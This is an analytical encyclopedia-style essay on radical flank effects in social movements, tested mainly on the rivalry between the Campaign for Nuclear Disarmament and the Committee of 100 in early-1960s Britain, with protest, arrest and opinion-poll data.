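# Radical flank effects in anti-nuclear civil disobedience campaigns

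## What a radical flank effect is, and which anti-nuclear groups it concerns

A radical flank effect is a gain or loss that the more radical groups in a social movement cause for its moderate organizations. Sociologists call the effect positive if the radicals increase the moderates' support, money, access to officials or progress on policy, and negative if they reduce any of these. The radical flank is made up of groups whose tactics or demands outsiders see as more extreme than those of the rest of the movement. Moderate organizations are those that outsiders find more acceptable, usually because they keep to lawful methods.

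Movements against nuclear weapons have had both moderate and radical groups since the late 1950s. In Britain and the United States, large organizations lobbied legislators, bought newspaper advertisements and led legal marches, while smaller groups sat down in roads, camped outside air bases or hammered on missile parts. The radical groups mostly practiced civil disobedience, which is open, nonviolent law-breaking meant to change a law or policy. Nonviolent direct action is a wider term that covers any physical obstruction or intervention that does no violence to people, whether or not it breaks the law. For three decades, activists argued over whether such action got people to listen to the cause or made its respectable advocates seem eccentric.

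### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the phrase "radical flank" in her book on American feminism, *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975). In Freeman's account, revolutionary women's groups made other feminists look respectable by comparison. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, summarize the argument that lesbian and socialist feminists strengthened the bargaining position of reform organizations such as the National Organization for Women by pushing for more than the mainstream groups would have attempted.

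Freeman (1975) also wrote in *Acta Sociologica* that sociologists often confuse a movement with one of its organizations and then judge the movement's success by the organization's. Whether an organization prospers or falls apart is not a reliable measure of whether its cause is advancing.

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the full term "radical flank effect" and made the first systematic study of one. His encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* defines it as a process involving radicals, moderates and third parties outside the movement, through which the radicals' actions help or harm the moderates' reputation and effectiveness. By this definition, the effect depends on how third parties such as voters, donors, reporters or ministers react, not on disputes between radicals and moderates.

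Outsiders who have just read about activists blocking a road may find a petition sensible by comparison, which is the contrast effect. Or they may stop distinguishing the petitioners from the road-blockers and come to dislike both, which is guilt by association. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that psychologists have long studied these reactions as contrast and assimilation. Their survey experiments on animal rights and climate groups supported the contrast effect.

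Disruption may become serious enough that officials want a settlement, and they choose to negotiate it with the moderates. The political scientist Devashree Gupta has put this choice into a bargaining model. Chenoweth and Schock's precedents include American labor history, in which collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist organizations had mobilized in the early twentieth century. But officials may instead repress the whole movement, and people may stay away from peaceful marches because they expect trouble.

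### Haines's study of civil rights funding

Haines used financial data to test the common belief that black militants in the 1960s provoked a white backlash and so damaged mainstream civil rights organizations. Haines published a first analysis in 1984, covering 1957 to 1970, and a book in 1988. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of the book, describes how the study worked.

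Haines gathered figures on what he called the exogenous income of seven organizations, meaning financial support from outside them. It came from individuals, churches, labor unions, foundations, corporations, government and miscellaneous bodies such as fraternal societies. He ranked the organizations from most moderate to most radical: the National Urban League, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

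The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957 as militancy grew, whereas the backlash theory predicts that outside donors would have pulled back. The income of the movement as a whole climbed steeply during the 1960s, though the money going to SNCC and CORE fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding, because white donors who might once have thought the NAACP dangerous now saw it as the acceptable alternative to something worse. *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* (1988) extended his argument from money to law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, and Congress passed them during a racial crisis in which many black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual, legal methods.

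One weakness of the study is that, according to Morgan, 46 percent of the income figures are estimates or missing. This is less damaging than it sounds, because SCLC and CORE were the organizations that declined to share all their financial records, and the records are much fuller for the moderates, whose income the study is meant to explain. Morgan also objects that Haines credited the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making moderates acceptable but left both out of the income analysis.

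Timing is a more serious problem, because the moderates' income began rising in 1957, three years before SNCC existed and nine years before "Black Power" became a slogan. Militancy may have steepened the rise, but it cannot have started it. It is also unclear what the donors who left the radicals were reacting to. JTA's *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support*, a news report from the time, describes a *New York Times* survey that found CORE, SNCC and SCLC all losing income from northern liberals, in significant part because of accusations of anti-Semitism against some of the more extreme groups. A CORE official said that contributions had dropped after a member of a local chapter made an anti-Semitic remark in public. If some of those donors gave to the NAACP instead, that would count as a positive flank effect for the NAACP, though the movement as a whole would have no more money. SCLC's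 losses are also hard to reconcile with a purely positive effect. King's organization was committed to nonviolence and stood near the middle of Haines's ranking, yet it lost money alongside the militants, as one would expect if donors held the militants' conduct against it.

Haines's conclusion still fits a good deal of the evidence. A transfer of money from radicals to moderates cannot explain a large increase in total funding, and institutional donors behaved roughly as he supposed. Grant records examined by the Rockefeller Archive Center show that the Ford Foundation favored established organizations working in education and law in the late 1960s. Haines's study makes it hard to argue that militancy cut off the moderates' funds, but it is much less certain how much of the new money came in because of militancy.

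### Radical in tactics, radical in demands

Haines insisted that "radical" is a relative term that depends on how legitimate outside audiences consider a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics. A group can therefore gain or lose the label without changing. Many white Americans, for example, regarded the NAACP as radical before there were groups to its left.

Chenoweth and Schock distinguish three ways scholars have used the word "radical". The first concerns methods, with nonviolent direct action counted as more radical than conventional politics, and violence as more radical still. The second concerns how much change a group wants, from small reforms to revolution. The third concerns rhetoric, ideology and willingness to compromise. A group can be radical in one sense and moderate in another, and two groups in the same movement may differ in only one sense.

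Peaceful protesters can therefore be a radical flank. The few thousand people who sat on a London pavement in 1961 and waited for the police to carry them away threatened nobody, but their tactic went well beyond what the larger anti-nuclear organization alongside them would endorse. In the American civil rights movement, the same tactic came to be seen as moderate. Some scholars have argued that Black Power militants made the public more willing to accept nonviolent action because it seemed less alarming by comparison.

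Anti-nuclear groups are especially hard to classify because a group can obey the law and still make a demand that some people consider radical. The most divisive demand in the British movement was unilateralism, which meant that Britain should give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. The main law-abiding organization in the movement held this position. A Conservative minister would already have considered it extreme, and would have seen the protesters sitting on the pavement as merely less polite. A Labour activist who supported unilateralism would have seen the same organization as the movement's sensible wing. Whether a contrast effect was possible therefore depended on the observer.

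Most research has not separated radical tactics from radical agendas, because groups with radical tactics usually have radical agendas too. Simpson and colleagues give this as a reason for varying the two independently in an experiment. Chenoweth and Schock instead studied only armed flanks. They examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all of which sought to remove a government, end an occupation or secede, and found no sign that a simultaneous armed struggle made success more likely. Armed flanks were associated with lower popular participation, which was associated with failure. This is sound evidence that armed flanks do not help mass movements, but it has little direct bearing on the anti-nuclear campaigns, whose radical flanks were unarmed and whose moderates wanted an elected government to change its policy.

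Radical groups probably begin to harm moderate ones when they turn to violence. Chenoweth and Schock cite research on the American anti-abortion movement in which moderate organizations could benefit from the extreme rhetoric of more rigid groups, but had to distance themselves or suffer for the association once those groups became violent. Much of the later argument among anti-nuclear activists was about where violence began, and whether cutting a fence or denting a warhead counted.

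### Four outcomes that can diverge

People who disagree about whether militants help are often talking about different effects. Militants can affect the moderates' popularity, meaning public support for a particular organization. They can also affect support for the demand, such as a test ban or the removal of missiles, which people may favor while disliking the people who march for it. Finally, they can affect the moderates' resources (members, money, volunteers and leaders) and their access to government, meaning whether ministers, legislators and officials will meet the moderates and take their proposals seriously.

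Haines found that moderates' resources grew in the United States during the 1960s, but work by the political scientist Omar Wasow, which Chenoweth and Schock contrast with Haines's, suggests that violent protest reduced public support for the movement. Wasow found that across thousands of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s, proximity to violent protest moved voters toward Republican candidates, while nonviolent protest moved them toward Democrats. Nationally, more violent protest led more survey respondents to name "law and order" as the country's chief priority, and more nonviolent protest led more of them to name civil rights. Haines and Wasow can both be right, since a donor who already sympathized with the movement might give more after a riot, while a wavering voter a few miles away might turn against the cause.

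For this reason Chenoweth and Schock object to treating funding as success. They call money and attention process goals, meaning that they are useful for reaching other goals, and gaining them may bring a strategic disadvantage that takes years to appear. They also cite an older study by the sociologist William Gamson of 53 groups, chosen at random from those that had challenged American authorities between 1800 and 1945. Less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant organization pursued the same interests.

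The organization with the best access to officials need not be the one with the most members or the best poll ratings. *Waves of Contention* (2015), a study of the civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, distinguishes a conservative flank from the moderates and finds that this flank helps link the movement to state officials. Chenoweth and Schock summarize research on the Texas women's movement, where moderate factions gained openings with political elites by publicly distancing themselves from radicals. Such a break might improve an organization's access but drive away some of its keenest volunteers.

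Different kinds of diversity within a movement seem to affect different outcomes. Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, found that a wider range of goals among black civil rights organizations raised the rate of protest, while a wider range of tactics raised the likelihood of winning a desired policy. This lends some support to the militants' case on policy, though a movement can have varied tactics without having a radical flank.

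### Why a before-and-after comparison cannot settle the matter

Looking at how moderates fare after militants appear can mislead anyone trying to detect a flank effect, because militants do not appear at random. Simpson and colleagues describe how a group may turn to radical tactics as a last resort because a moderate rival is winning the public's attention and support. An observer might then credit the radicals with the moderates' success, when that success came first and led the group to radicalize.

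A movement's failure can also radicalize some of its members. As political opportunities narrowed for the American student movement against the Vietnam War, one wing of its leading organization became more willing to use violence, while the other warned that throwing rocks at police officers would alienate the public. *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* (Kretschmer, 2025) uses the case to show how outside circumstances split a group. An observer who saw only that decline followed militancy would blame the militants for a decline that may already have begun.

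Kretschmer argues that members have less reason to settle their differences in good times, because there are enough recruits and donations to sustain a breakaway group. Competition for recruits and donations also pushes groups toward the extremes in search of a niche. Olzak and Ryo found something similar in the civil rights movement, where the diversity of goals and tactics depended largely on the number of organizations, the movement's resources and the number of protests it started. The rising income in Haines's figures may therefore have helped to create the radical flank, as well as resulting from it.

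Sometimes an outside event affects both wings of a movement at once. In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in western Europe. The decision led British women to set up a protest camp outside a base, and thousands of frightened people to join a lawful campaign that had been nearly dormant. Anyone who simply compared the campaign's membership before and after the camp began would credit the campers with recruits who had joined because of the missiles. Kretschmer suggests that a movement's splits and its decline may also share a cause, and cites research which found that the British movement's disagreements over policy and strategy had existed from the start and only became more visible as it shrank.

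Better research designs exist, though few suit a national campaign. Biggs and Andrews compared 334 cities in the American South to see whether civil rights organizations grew more in those that had sit-ins, which at least holds the national mood constant. Randomized experiments rule out reverse causation but use short descriptions of campaigns instead of real ones. For the anti-nuclear cases, the most useful evidence is often the month-by-month order of events and the reasons that members, donors, editors and officials gave at the time for joining, donating, publishing or granting access.

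### The anti-nuclear groups

Protest against nuclear weapons came in two main waves, each with both militants and moderates. The first began in the 1950s and declined after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and the second ran from the late 1970s to the end of the Cold War. The political scientist Michael Heaney observes that the American movement has been mostly dormant since the early 1990s.

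The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), launched in February 1958, was the large, lawful organization in Britain, and it called on the country to renounce nuclear weapons unilaterally. The Direct Action Committee, a small pacifist group formed in 1957, organized the first march to the weapons establishment at Aldermaston at Easter 1958 and later obstructed missile bases. The Committee of 100, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others founded in October 1960, tried to organize obstruction on a mass scale through sit-downs in central London and at military sites, and it lasted until 1968. Both committees largely shared CND's central demand, so they were radical mostly in their methods.

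The American moderates of the first wave joined the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which started in 1957 and sought to end nuclear testing by international agreement. It had 130 chapters and 25,000 members by 1958, according to Kretschmer. Pacifists set up the more radical Committee for Non-Violent Action in 1957, and it merged into the War Resisters League in 1968. Its members trespassed at the Nevada test site and tried to sail into the Pacific testing zone. Their demands were also more radical than SANE's, because many of them rejected all military force.

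The Greenham Common Women's Peace Camp began in September 1981, when marchers from Wales, most of them women, reached the air base in Berkshire that was due to receive American cruise missiles. Women lived outside the fence until 2000, blockading the gates and repeatedly breaking in. The moderate group in this case was again CND, which had revived in 1980 and was opposing the same missiles with some of the largest legal demonstrations in British history.

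The two American groups of the 1980s, the Nuclear Freeze campaign and the Plowshares activists, were the furthest apart. The Freeze campaign grew out of a 1980 appeal by the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg and asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In *Moral Witness and Political Instrumentality in U.S. Peace Movements*, Nepstad treats it as an example of political instrumentality, in which a movement tries to change policy by showing leaders how much support a proposal has. Its lobbyists politely requested small cuts in weapons spending to keep elected officials receptive. The Plowshares activists, most of them religious pacifists, went to prison for damaging weapons. They started in September 1980, when eight people entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania, hammered on missile nose cones and poured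 blood on documents. Their tactics later spread to Europe and Australia.

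## Competition for leaders, members and money: the Committee of 100 and CND, 1960–1964

A militant group can weaken a moderate one without changing anyone's mind about the cause they share. Both need speakers, organizers, volunteers and donations, and if only a limited number of people will provide these, the militants gain at the moderates' expense. But militants can also bring in new supporters. When newspapers report an arrest, some readers take an interest in the issue for the first time, and because most of them would rather join a march than go to prison, the moderate organization gains recruits without any effort of its own.

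The Committee of 100 and CND are a good case for telling these apart, because the Committee recruited from CND's ranks and at first had the same goal. Greer (1963) pointed out in *Tremble, Dammit!*, a hostile history of the movement in *The Spectator*, that CND had no formal membership and so could not expel anyone. For the same reason, nobody can count how many people left CND for the Committee. The remaining evidence is budgets, opinion polls, attendance at marches, and the record of who resigned and why.

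### Collins's plan for the Labour Party

CND's chairman was John Collins, a canon of St Paul's Cathedral who had earlier helped lead a campaign against the death penalty. Milan Rai, the editor of the pacifist newspaper *Peace News*, writes in an essay for ZNetwork that a committee of eminent people ran that campaign as a short burst of publicity and lobbying from 1955 to 1957. The committee won a law that limited hanging, then closed the campaign when it could expect nothing more from the government of the day. Collins wanted CND to work the same way, with well-known people persuading the Labour Party to renounce the bomb and the next Labour government carrying out the policy.

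The plan depended on trade unionists and Labour politicians feeling comfortable associating with CND. According to a history of these years in Peace News, Collins thought that for CND "to identify itself with illegalities would be to alienate its potential supporters" inside and outside the labor movement.

The Direct Action Committee tested this fear before the Committee of 100 existed. In December 1958 its members tried to enter a missile base under construction at North Pickenham in Norfolk. Workmen attacked them, and an air force policeman threw one of the organizers, Pat Arrowsmith, into an icy pond. A national newspaper confused the two groups and accused CND of sabotage. Collins publicly dissociated CND from the action. This angered many activists, especially because there had been no sabotage. CND's executive promised that, as far as possible, it would neither publicly repudiate civil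 disobedience nor formally associate itself with it.

At CND's conference in March 1959, the executive threatened to resign together if delegates passed a motion in favor of civil disobedience. *'If at first you don't succeed ...'* (Bulkeley, Goodwin and colleagues, 1981), a detailed account in the Marxist journal *International Socialism*, reports that the motion lost by only 109 votes to 77. CND and the Direct Action Committee then found a way to work together. In January 1960 the Committee held a sit-down at the Harrington missile base in Northamptonshire while Collins led a lawful march past it. Later that year CND's conference declared that people could take part in direct action and still belong to CND.

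CND grew quickly between 1958 and 1960. About 10,000 people attended the rally at the end of the first Aldermaston march in 1958, and 15,000 to 20,000 came in 1959. Estimates for 1960 run from 30,000 to 100,000. By spring 1960, CND had 500 adult groups, 160 youth groups and 100 college groups. The Direct Action Committee, by its own estimate, had 1,600 active supporters within a day's return journey of London. Although it had started the Aldermaston marches, it was too small to compete with CND for people or money.

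### Russell's two arguments

In mid-1960 Ralph Schoenman, a young American, proposed mass civil disobedience to Bertrand Russell. Russell was president of CND and also supported the Direct Action Committee, though he felt that its members too often acted to ease their own consciences. Schoenman wanted to combine the Direct Action Committee's methods with CND's numbers.

In *Civil disobedience*, published in the *New Statesman* the day before the first sit-down, Russell (1961) defended civil disobedience as a means of propaganda. He left aside conscientious objectors, who disobey a law because it commands something wicked. He argued that busy citizens form their opinions from whatever information is easily available, and that politicians, official experts, newspapers and broadcasters were misleading them about nuclear weapons. CND had done valuable work to correct this, he wrote, but journalists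 were growing familiar with its activities and were less sure that they made news. He concluded that campaigners had to supplement marches with actions that reporters were sure to cover.

Russell also argued that most people felt powerless against governments and were completely mistaken. If everyone who disapproved of nuclear policy joined in massive civil disobedience, he argued, they could make the policy impossible to carry out. He thought this argument might be more important than his other one.

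The two arguments call for different campaigns. A campaign for publicity needs a few thousand people, some of them famous, and can bring recruits to a lawful organization working alongside it, whereas a campaign of obstruction needs far more people, most of them willing to go to prison, and if it succeeds it does not need to win over the Labour Party. Sedgwick (1961), in *The Direction of Action*, reported that after the first sit-down Russell spoke of ever more disobedient actions until the government had to imprison thousands or abdicate. Yet the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 27181* quotes a letter of December 1960 in which Russell wrote that the criterion for choosing a kind of civil disobedience was "the effect on public opinion". By that criterion, opinion polls are a fair test of the campaign he started.

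### The break of October 1960

Russell planned the new group without telling Collins. According to CND's own history, he hoped to launch it after a unilateralist victory at the Labour Party conference that autumn. In September he told Collins that he meant to speak at a CND rally in support of direct action, but others talked him out of it because it might affect the Labour vote. Then an invitation to join the Committee went by mistake to John Connell, a Conservative military historian, who gave it to the press. The *Evening Standard* printed it on the eve of the conference.

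Collins called the new committee "the greatest possible mistake", arguing that CND was making good progress by legal methods. CND's leaders rebuked Russell, who resigned as president. Collins and Russell also disliked each other, which made the quarrel worse. The Committee of 100 held its first meeting on October 22.

The leak was close to a worst case for Collins's theory. Delegates learned that CND's president was planning to break the law just before they voted on CND's central demand, and they passed it anyway. One unilateralist motion won by 403,000 votes and a more explicit one by 43,000. (Unions cast their votes in blocks, on behalf of all their members, and many had settled their position months earlier, so the news had little chance to change the result.)

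CND lost its best-known figure and now had to compete for celebrities with the Committee, whose members included the playwrights John Osborne and Arnold Wesker and the painter Augustus John. MayDay Rooms' *Committee of 100* explains that the Committee had a hundred members to discourage the police from singling out individuals after a mass action. Several of the famous members never came to a second meeting, so CND probably lost less celebrity support than the list suggests.

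### From the first sit-down to the canceled one

The Committee asked supporters to make a written pledge before an action, and would not go ahead with its first sit-down until it had 2,000 pledges. The table lists its main actions. Most of the figures are from Bulkeley and colleagues.

| Date | Action | Taking part | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 18, 1961 | Sit-down outside the Ministry of Defence, London | 1,200 sitting, 3,000 marching in support | None |
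| April 29, 1961 | March down Whitehall and sit-down | 10,000 marching, over 2,000 sitting | 862 |
| September 17, 1961 | Banned demonstration in Trafalgar Square | 12,000 | 1,314 |
| September 17, 1961 | Sit-down at Holy Loch, Scotland | No reliable figure | 351 |
| December 9, 1961 | Sit-downs at several air bases and in city centers | 2,200 sitting | 850 |
| March 1962 | Sit-down in Parliament Square, London | 1,172 sitting | 1,172 |
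| September 9, 1962 | Sit-down planned at the Air Ministry, London | 3,900 pledges against a target of 7,000 | Canceled |

Accounts differ on some of these numbers. Rai and *Peace News* put the February sit-down at about 4,000, which is close to the combined total of sitters and supporting marchers. For April 1961, Rai agrees with Bulkeley and colleagues on 862 arrests, and Cobelens, in *The Committee of 100*, says over 800. Some accounts give 826, which is probably 862 with two digits reversed.

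At first the police tolerated the sit-downs, which annoyed Russell because an action without arrests was poor publicity. The mass arrests in April solved that problem, but few of those arrested wanted to go to prison, and most paid modest fines and went home. Sedgwick noted that after a smaller sit-down at Easter, only one of nearly thirty defendants chose jail over a fine.

In September the government gave the Committee the publicity it wanted. Magistrates told the leaders to promise a year's good behavior, and 32 went to prison for refusing. The court sentenced Russell, who was 89, to two months, then reduced it to a week. The Spectator's *Russell's Square* (1961), published two days before the sit-down, remarked that the authorities never had any idea where the storm would break in such affairs. The police banned the demonstration, but it became the largest the Committee ever held. CND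 attributes part of the turnout to the ban itself, saying that people came to defend civil liberties and to protest at the treatment of the Russells. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall in August and the Soviet Union had just resumed nuclear testing, which must also have increased the turnout.

The Committee's organizers took the September demonstration as a sign that they could move from publicity to obstruction. They planned to walk onto air bases in December, above all Wethersfield in Essex, and called for 50,000 people. About 600 sat down at Wethersfield, facing some 5,000 air force personnel and 900 police. CND puts the national turnout at 7,000, presumably including those who marched in support. Both figures were far below 50,000, and the organizers were bitterly disappointed.

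Just before the protests, police arrested six of the Committee's staff under the Official Secrets Act, a law meant mainly for spies. In February 1962 a court sentenced the five men to 18 months in prison and the one woman, Helen Allegranza, to 12. The government had found that it could answer mass civil disobedience by imprisoning a few organizers for a long time and fining everybody else. Supporters kept turning out at first, as the arrests in Parliament Square that March show. But the Committee had already voted 32 to 12 against returning to Wethersfield, and a sit-down at Holy Loch in June led to fewer than half as many arrests as the year before. In September the Air Ministry plan failed for lack of pledges, and the Committee held a legal rally instead.

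Members of the Committee of 100 had one more great publicity success. According to Carroll's *Danger Official Secrets and the Spies for Peace*, four of them searched the countryside near Reading on February 16, 1963, and got into a secret bunker from which officials would govern the region after a nuclear attack. On a second visit they took a suitcase of material. During that year's Aldermaston march, activists calling themselves the Spies for Peace published the findings, along with a leaflet inviting marchers to leave the route and visit the bunker. Thousands did so, ignoring CND's marshals. Collins denounced the Spies on television and kept their information out of CND's newspaper, *Sanity*.

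### Marchers and money

Bulkeley and colleagues reject what they call the liberal myth, the belief that civil disobedience destroyed popular support for CND. Their main evidence is turnout at the final rally of the Aldermaston march, which drew an estimated 150,000 people at Easter 1961 and about as many in 1962, before and after the Committee's busiest months. They argue that the publicity for the sit-downs must have made both crowds larger.

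The 1961 march is weak evidence for that argument. It took place at the beginning of April, when the Committee had held only one sit-down, which was orderly and led to no arrests. Attendance had also been rising steeply for three years, and CND had just won the vote at the Labour conference. The 1962 march is better evidence. By then the public had seen more than 3,000 arrests and the trial of the six organizers, yet the crowd was about the same size as the year before. If guilt by association had been driving away large numbers of lawful marchers, the effect should have been visible by that Easter. But attendance had not grown either, although the sit-downs had brought the movement more attention than ever over the previous year.

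In 1963 the march shrank for the first time, although Bulkeley and colleagues say the Spies for Peace publicity brought a large turnout on the last day. In 1964 CND cut the march to a single day, and only 10,000 to 20,000 people attended the rally.

There is less evidence about money. The Committee received more in donations in its first year than CND had in its own first year, which shows that militants could raise funds but not that the donors would otherwise have given to CND. CND had an annual budget of £30,000 in 1961 and had started a newspaper that claimed a circulation of 40,000, so it was not short of money while the Committee flourished. By 1963 CND was struggling to sustain £1,000 a month, and the Committee was in debt and had split into regional groups. That both declined together suggests that the supply of donors and volunteers was shrinking. If the two had mainly been competing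 for the same people, CND should have recovered as the Committee weakened.

Interviews with former Committee members also cast doubt on the idea that the Committee simply took its members from CND. Carroll (2011) interviewed 24 of them for *'Fill the jails'* and found that the two memberships overlapped only in part. Many of the interviewees came from left-wing or anarchist backgrounds and wanted to challenge the authorities rather than petition them. Some might never have worked for CND under Collins. But the interviews took place some forty years later, and those who took part were probably among the more committed members. The thousands who sat down once and paid a fine may have had much more in common with CND's ordinary marchers.

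### Publicity and its costs

Even critics agreed that the Committee got attention. According to CND's history, Russell's imprisonment raised the profile of the anti-nuclear movement enormously. Greer, who disliked the Committee, wrote that it and Russell took most of the publicity in 1961, except at the time of the Aldermaston march.

That exception was only partial. At the end of the 1961 march, Schoenman led about 500 people away to a sit-down at the American embassy in Grosvenor Square, where the police arrested him and several others. According to Bulkeley and colleagues, all the publicity the next day went to the sit-down and not to the 150,000 who had marched lawfully. The militants took coverage that CND would otherwise have had. Collins and the left-wing Labour weekly *Tribune* condemned the "lunatic fringe" behind the sit-down. Russell's jailing in September did not displace coverage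 in this way, because CND had no comparable event then.

Greer described the serious press's coverage as attentive but mostly critical. *The Times* complained that the protesters hid disputable assumptions about diplomacy behind simple moral assertions. In Greer's view, the public saw nuclear disarmers as a sincere but misguided rabble led by eccentric celebrities. He blamed this image partly on direct action, but also on the popular papers' reporting of CND's lawful Aldermaston march and on Communist attempts to get into the movement. Bulkeley and colleagues, writing from the opposite political side, also thought that the public made no distinction between CND and the sit-downs. A contrast effect requires outsiders to tell the two groups apart, and many apparently did not.

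At the end of 1961, just after the failure at Wethersfield, a leading Committee member said that "we have become a public spectacle", a rowdy show cut off from general opinion. The remark was about the Committee's own isolation. It is often used as evidence that the militants damaged the movement, but it would show damage to CND only if the public's impatience with the Committee had spread to CND, which has to be checked against opinion polls.

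CND's active supporters were much less worried than its chairman. In March 1961 their conference reaffirmed CND's commitment to legal methods but congratulated both direct action groups, and described the three approaches as "three techniques in a united attack on preparations for nuclear war". CND still holds that position. Sedgwick noted that the same conference refused to concentrate CND's efforts on the Labour Party, so the delegates were rejecting Collins's plan as well as being polite to his rivals. But they met before the mass arrests, and the views of delegates who already approved of direct action are not evidence of how trade union officials or undecided voters saw it.

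Collins came to a harsher conclusion. When he resigned as chairman in 1964, he said that not all publicity was good publicity, and that whatever value the Committee had produced had to be weighed against "the dissensions, the quarrels and the disruption of unity" it had brought into the movement. He had taken part in the quarrel from the start, and his public attacks on the direct actionists had helped to keep it going, but his complaint about disunity is still well supported. CND lost its president over the dispute, which also took up years of its leaders' time and led to open defiance of its marshals on its own march. Three Labour politicians, Michael Foot, Judith Hart and Anthony Greenwood, also left CND's National Council in 1963, but Labour had by then abandoned unilateralism, which could explain their departure just as well.

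### The polls

Rai's *Bruce's Tribe* lists the British polls on nuclear weapons that the political scientist Hugh Berrington collected for a study published in 1989. The polls from the period of the first movement are below.

| Date | Pollster | Position put to respondents | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1954 | Gallup | "We should not use atomic weapons in any circumstance" | 24% |
| April 1960 | Gallup | Britain should "give up nuclear weapons entirely" | 20% |
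| May 1963 | Gallup | Britain should "give up nuclear weapons entirely" | 23% |
| July 1963 | NOP | Britain should give up its independent deterrent | 24% |
| August 1963 | Butler and Stokes | Britain should have "nothing to do with nuclear weapons under any circumstances" | 15% |
| July 1964 | NOP | Britain should give up its independent deterrent | 16% |

Poll results can safely be compared only when the questions had the same wording. In the summer of 1963, two polls a month apart differed by nine points. The most likely reason is that one asked about a British deterrent and the other about having anything to do with nuclear weapons. A person could want Britain to scrap its own bombs and still welcome American protection. Berrington, quoted in Peace News, found that answers were "easily swayed by changes in wording" and called public attitudes fluid, ambivalent and contradictory.

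The two Gallup polls make the best comparison. The first came six months before the Committee's launch and the second a month after the Spies for Peace march, so they span almost all of the Committee's important actions. Support for unilateralism went from 20 to 23 percent. If Gallup interviewed about a thousand people each time, as was usual, a three-point difference could easily be chance. *Peace News* reports that other Gallup polls between the two gave results similar to the first. Neither the Committee's three years of sit-downs, mass arrests and trials nor CND's marches in the same period had a visible effect on how many people agreed with CND's demand.

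Estimates of support for unilateralism in 1960 differ. Bulkeley and colleagues say that polls registered 30 percent, and some contemporary research reported a decline in support during the Committee's most active period. If the 30 percent figure is right, CND had lost about a quarter of its sympathizers by 1963. But Bulkeley and colleagues give neither the pollster nor the question, and a looser question could easily account for a difference of ten points. Berrington's two figures are stronger evidence because they come from the same pollster and the same question wording.

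Russell's campaign gained publicity but not agreement, so it failed by his own criterion. There is also little evidence for Collins's fear, at least as far as the general public is concerned. The polls cannot show whether people thought worse of CND itself, because they measured opinion about the bomb, not about the protesters.

### Labour, Cuba and the test ban

The Labour Party dealt CND its most serious blow. Before the party conference voted for unilateralism in 1960, the Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, promised to "fight, fight and fight again" against it, and he made clear that he would ignore the decision. In October 1961 the conference reversed it by about three to one.

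The sequence of events suggests that something other than the sit-downs turned the unions against unilateralism, although Collins had predicted that the sit-downs would frighten them. Within two weeks of losing the vote, Gaitskell's supporters formed a group to overturn it. The Shopworkers' union abandoned unilateralism in March 1961, before the mass arrests began. Eleven unions eventually switched, and Bulkeley and colleagues attribute this to leadership changes, internal machinery and a compromise formula under which Britain would give up its own bomb but stay loyal to NATO. Unilateralist support in Labour's local constituency parties, which did not depend on union leaders, seems to have stayed fairly steady. Some union officials may still have found the Committee distasteful, but these other factors are enough to explain Gaitskell's victory.

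Labour's retreat also strengthened the Committee. Bulkeley and colleagues argue that activists turned to sit-downs in 1961 because they could see the conference victory slipping away.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 hurt both wings. Thousands of people filled Trafalgar Square, where the police arrested one speaker after another, and many went home feeling that protest was useless. Two prominent Committee activists left for the west of Ireland in the hope of surviving a nuclear war, and the newspapers reported this with relish. Campaigners had warned of imminent catastrophe for five years, and the crisis passed without one. Cobelens dates the decline in mass support from this point, though Greer reported that CND's officials believed they had gained supporters from the crisis. The crisis cannot have begun the Committee's decline, because the Air Ministry sit-down had collapsed seven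 weeks earlier.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Fear of fallout from such tests had helped to start the movement. In NOP polls using the same question a month before the treaty and a year later, support for giving up the British deterrent fell from 24 to 16 percent. This is the only clear drop in the series, and it came after the Committee's mass actions were over. The treaty is a plausible cause, but CND had grown fastest from late 1958 to September 1961, when the superpowers had also suspended testing. The march had also begun to shrink before the treaty, so the treaty probably deepened a decline already under way.

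### Who was to blame

Peggy Duff, CND's organizing secretary, blamed both wings for the campaign's decline. In her 1971 memoir, which Rai quotes, she wrote that too many of CND's leaders were paternalist and lacked the imagination or courage to lead the movement as it was. Its supporters, she wrote, "wanted to have their cake and eat it" by staying respectable while challenging the establishment, and she thought this contradiction had killed the campaign. She also observed that so many people sat down, paid their fines and went home that the Committee never stopped relying on leaders.

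The historian Richard Taylor reached a similar verdict in *Against the Bomb* (1988). He judged that the direct actionists lacked political coherence and had too few people and resources for their ambitious objectives (quoted in Anderson's 1988 review of the book, *CND First Time Around*). He also found the other factions' strategies inadequate. He credited the movement as a whole with making nonviolent direct action an almost commonplace technique of protest in Britain, which helped later campaigns more than it helped CND.

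Rai argues that both wings misjudged the problem by treating the bomb, like hanging, as a policy that could be separated from the rest of the British state. Events after Labour won the 1964 election support at least part of this argument. In its manifesto, the party had dismissed Polaris, the American submarine missile Britain had agreed to buy, as a pretence of independence, but the new prime minister, Harold Wilson, went ahead with the purchase. Even if Russell had never broken with Collins and Labour had never reversed its vote, a Labour government might still have kept the bomb.

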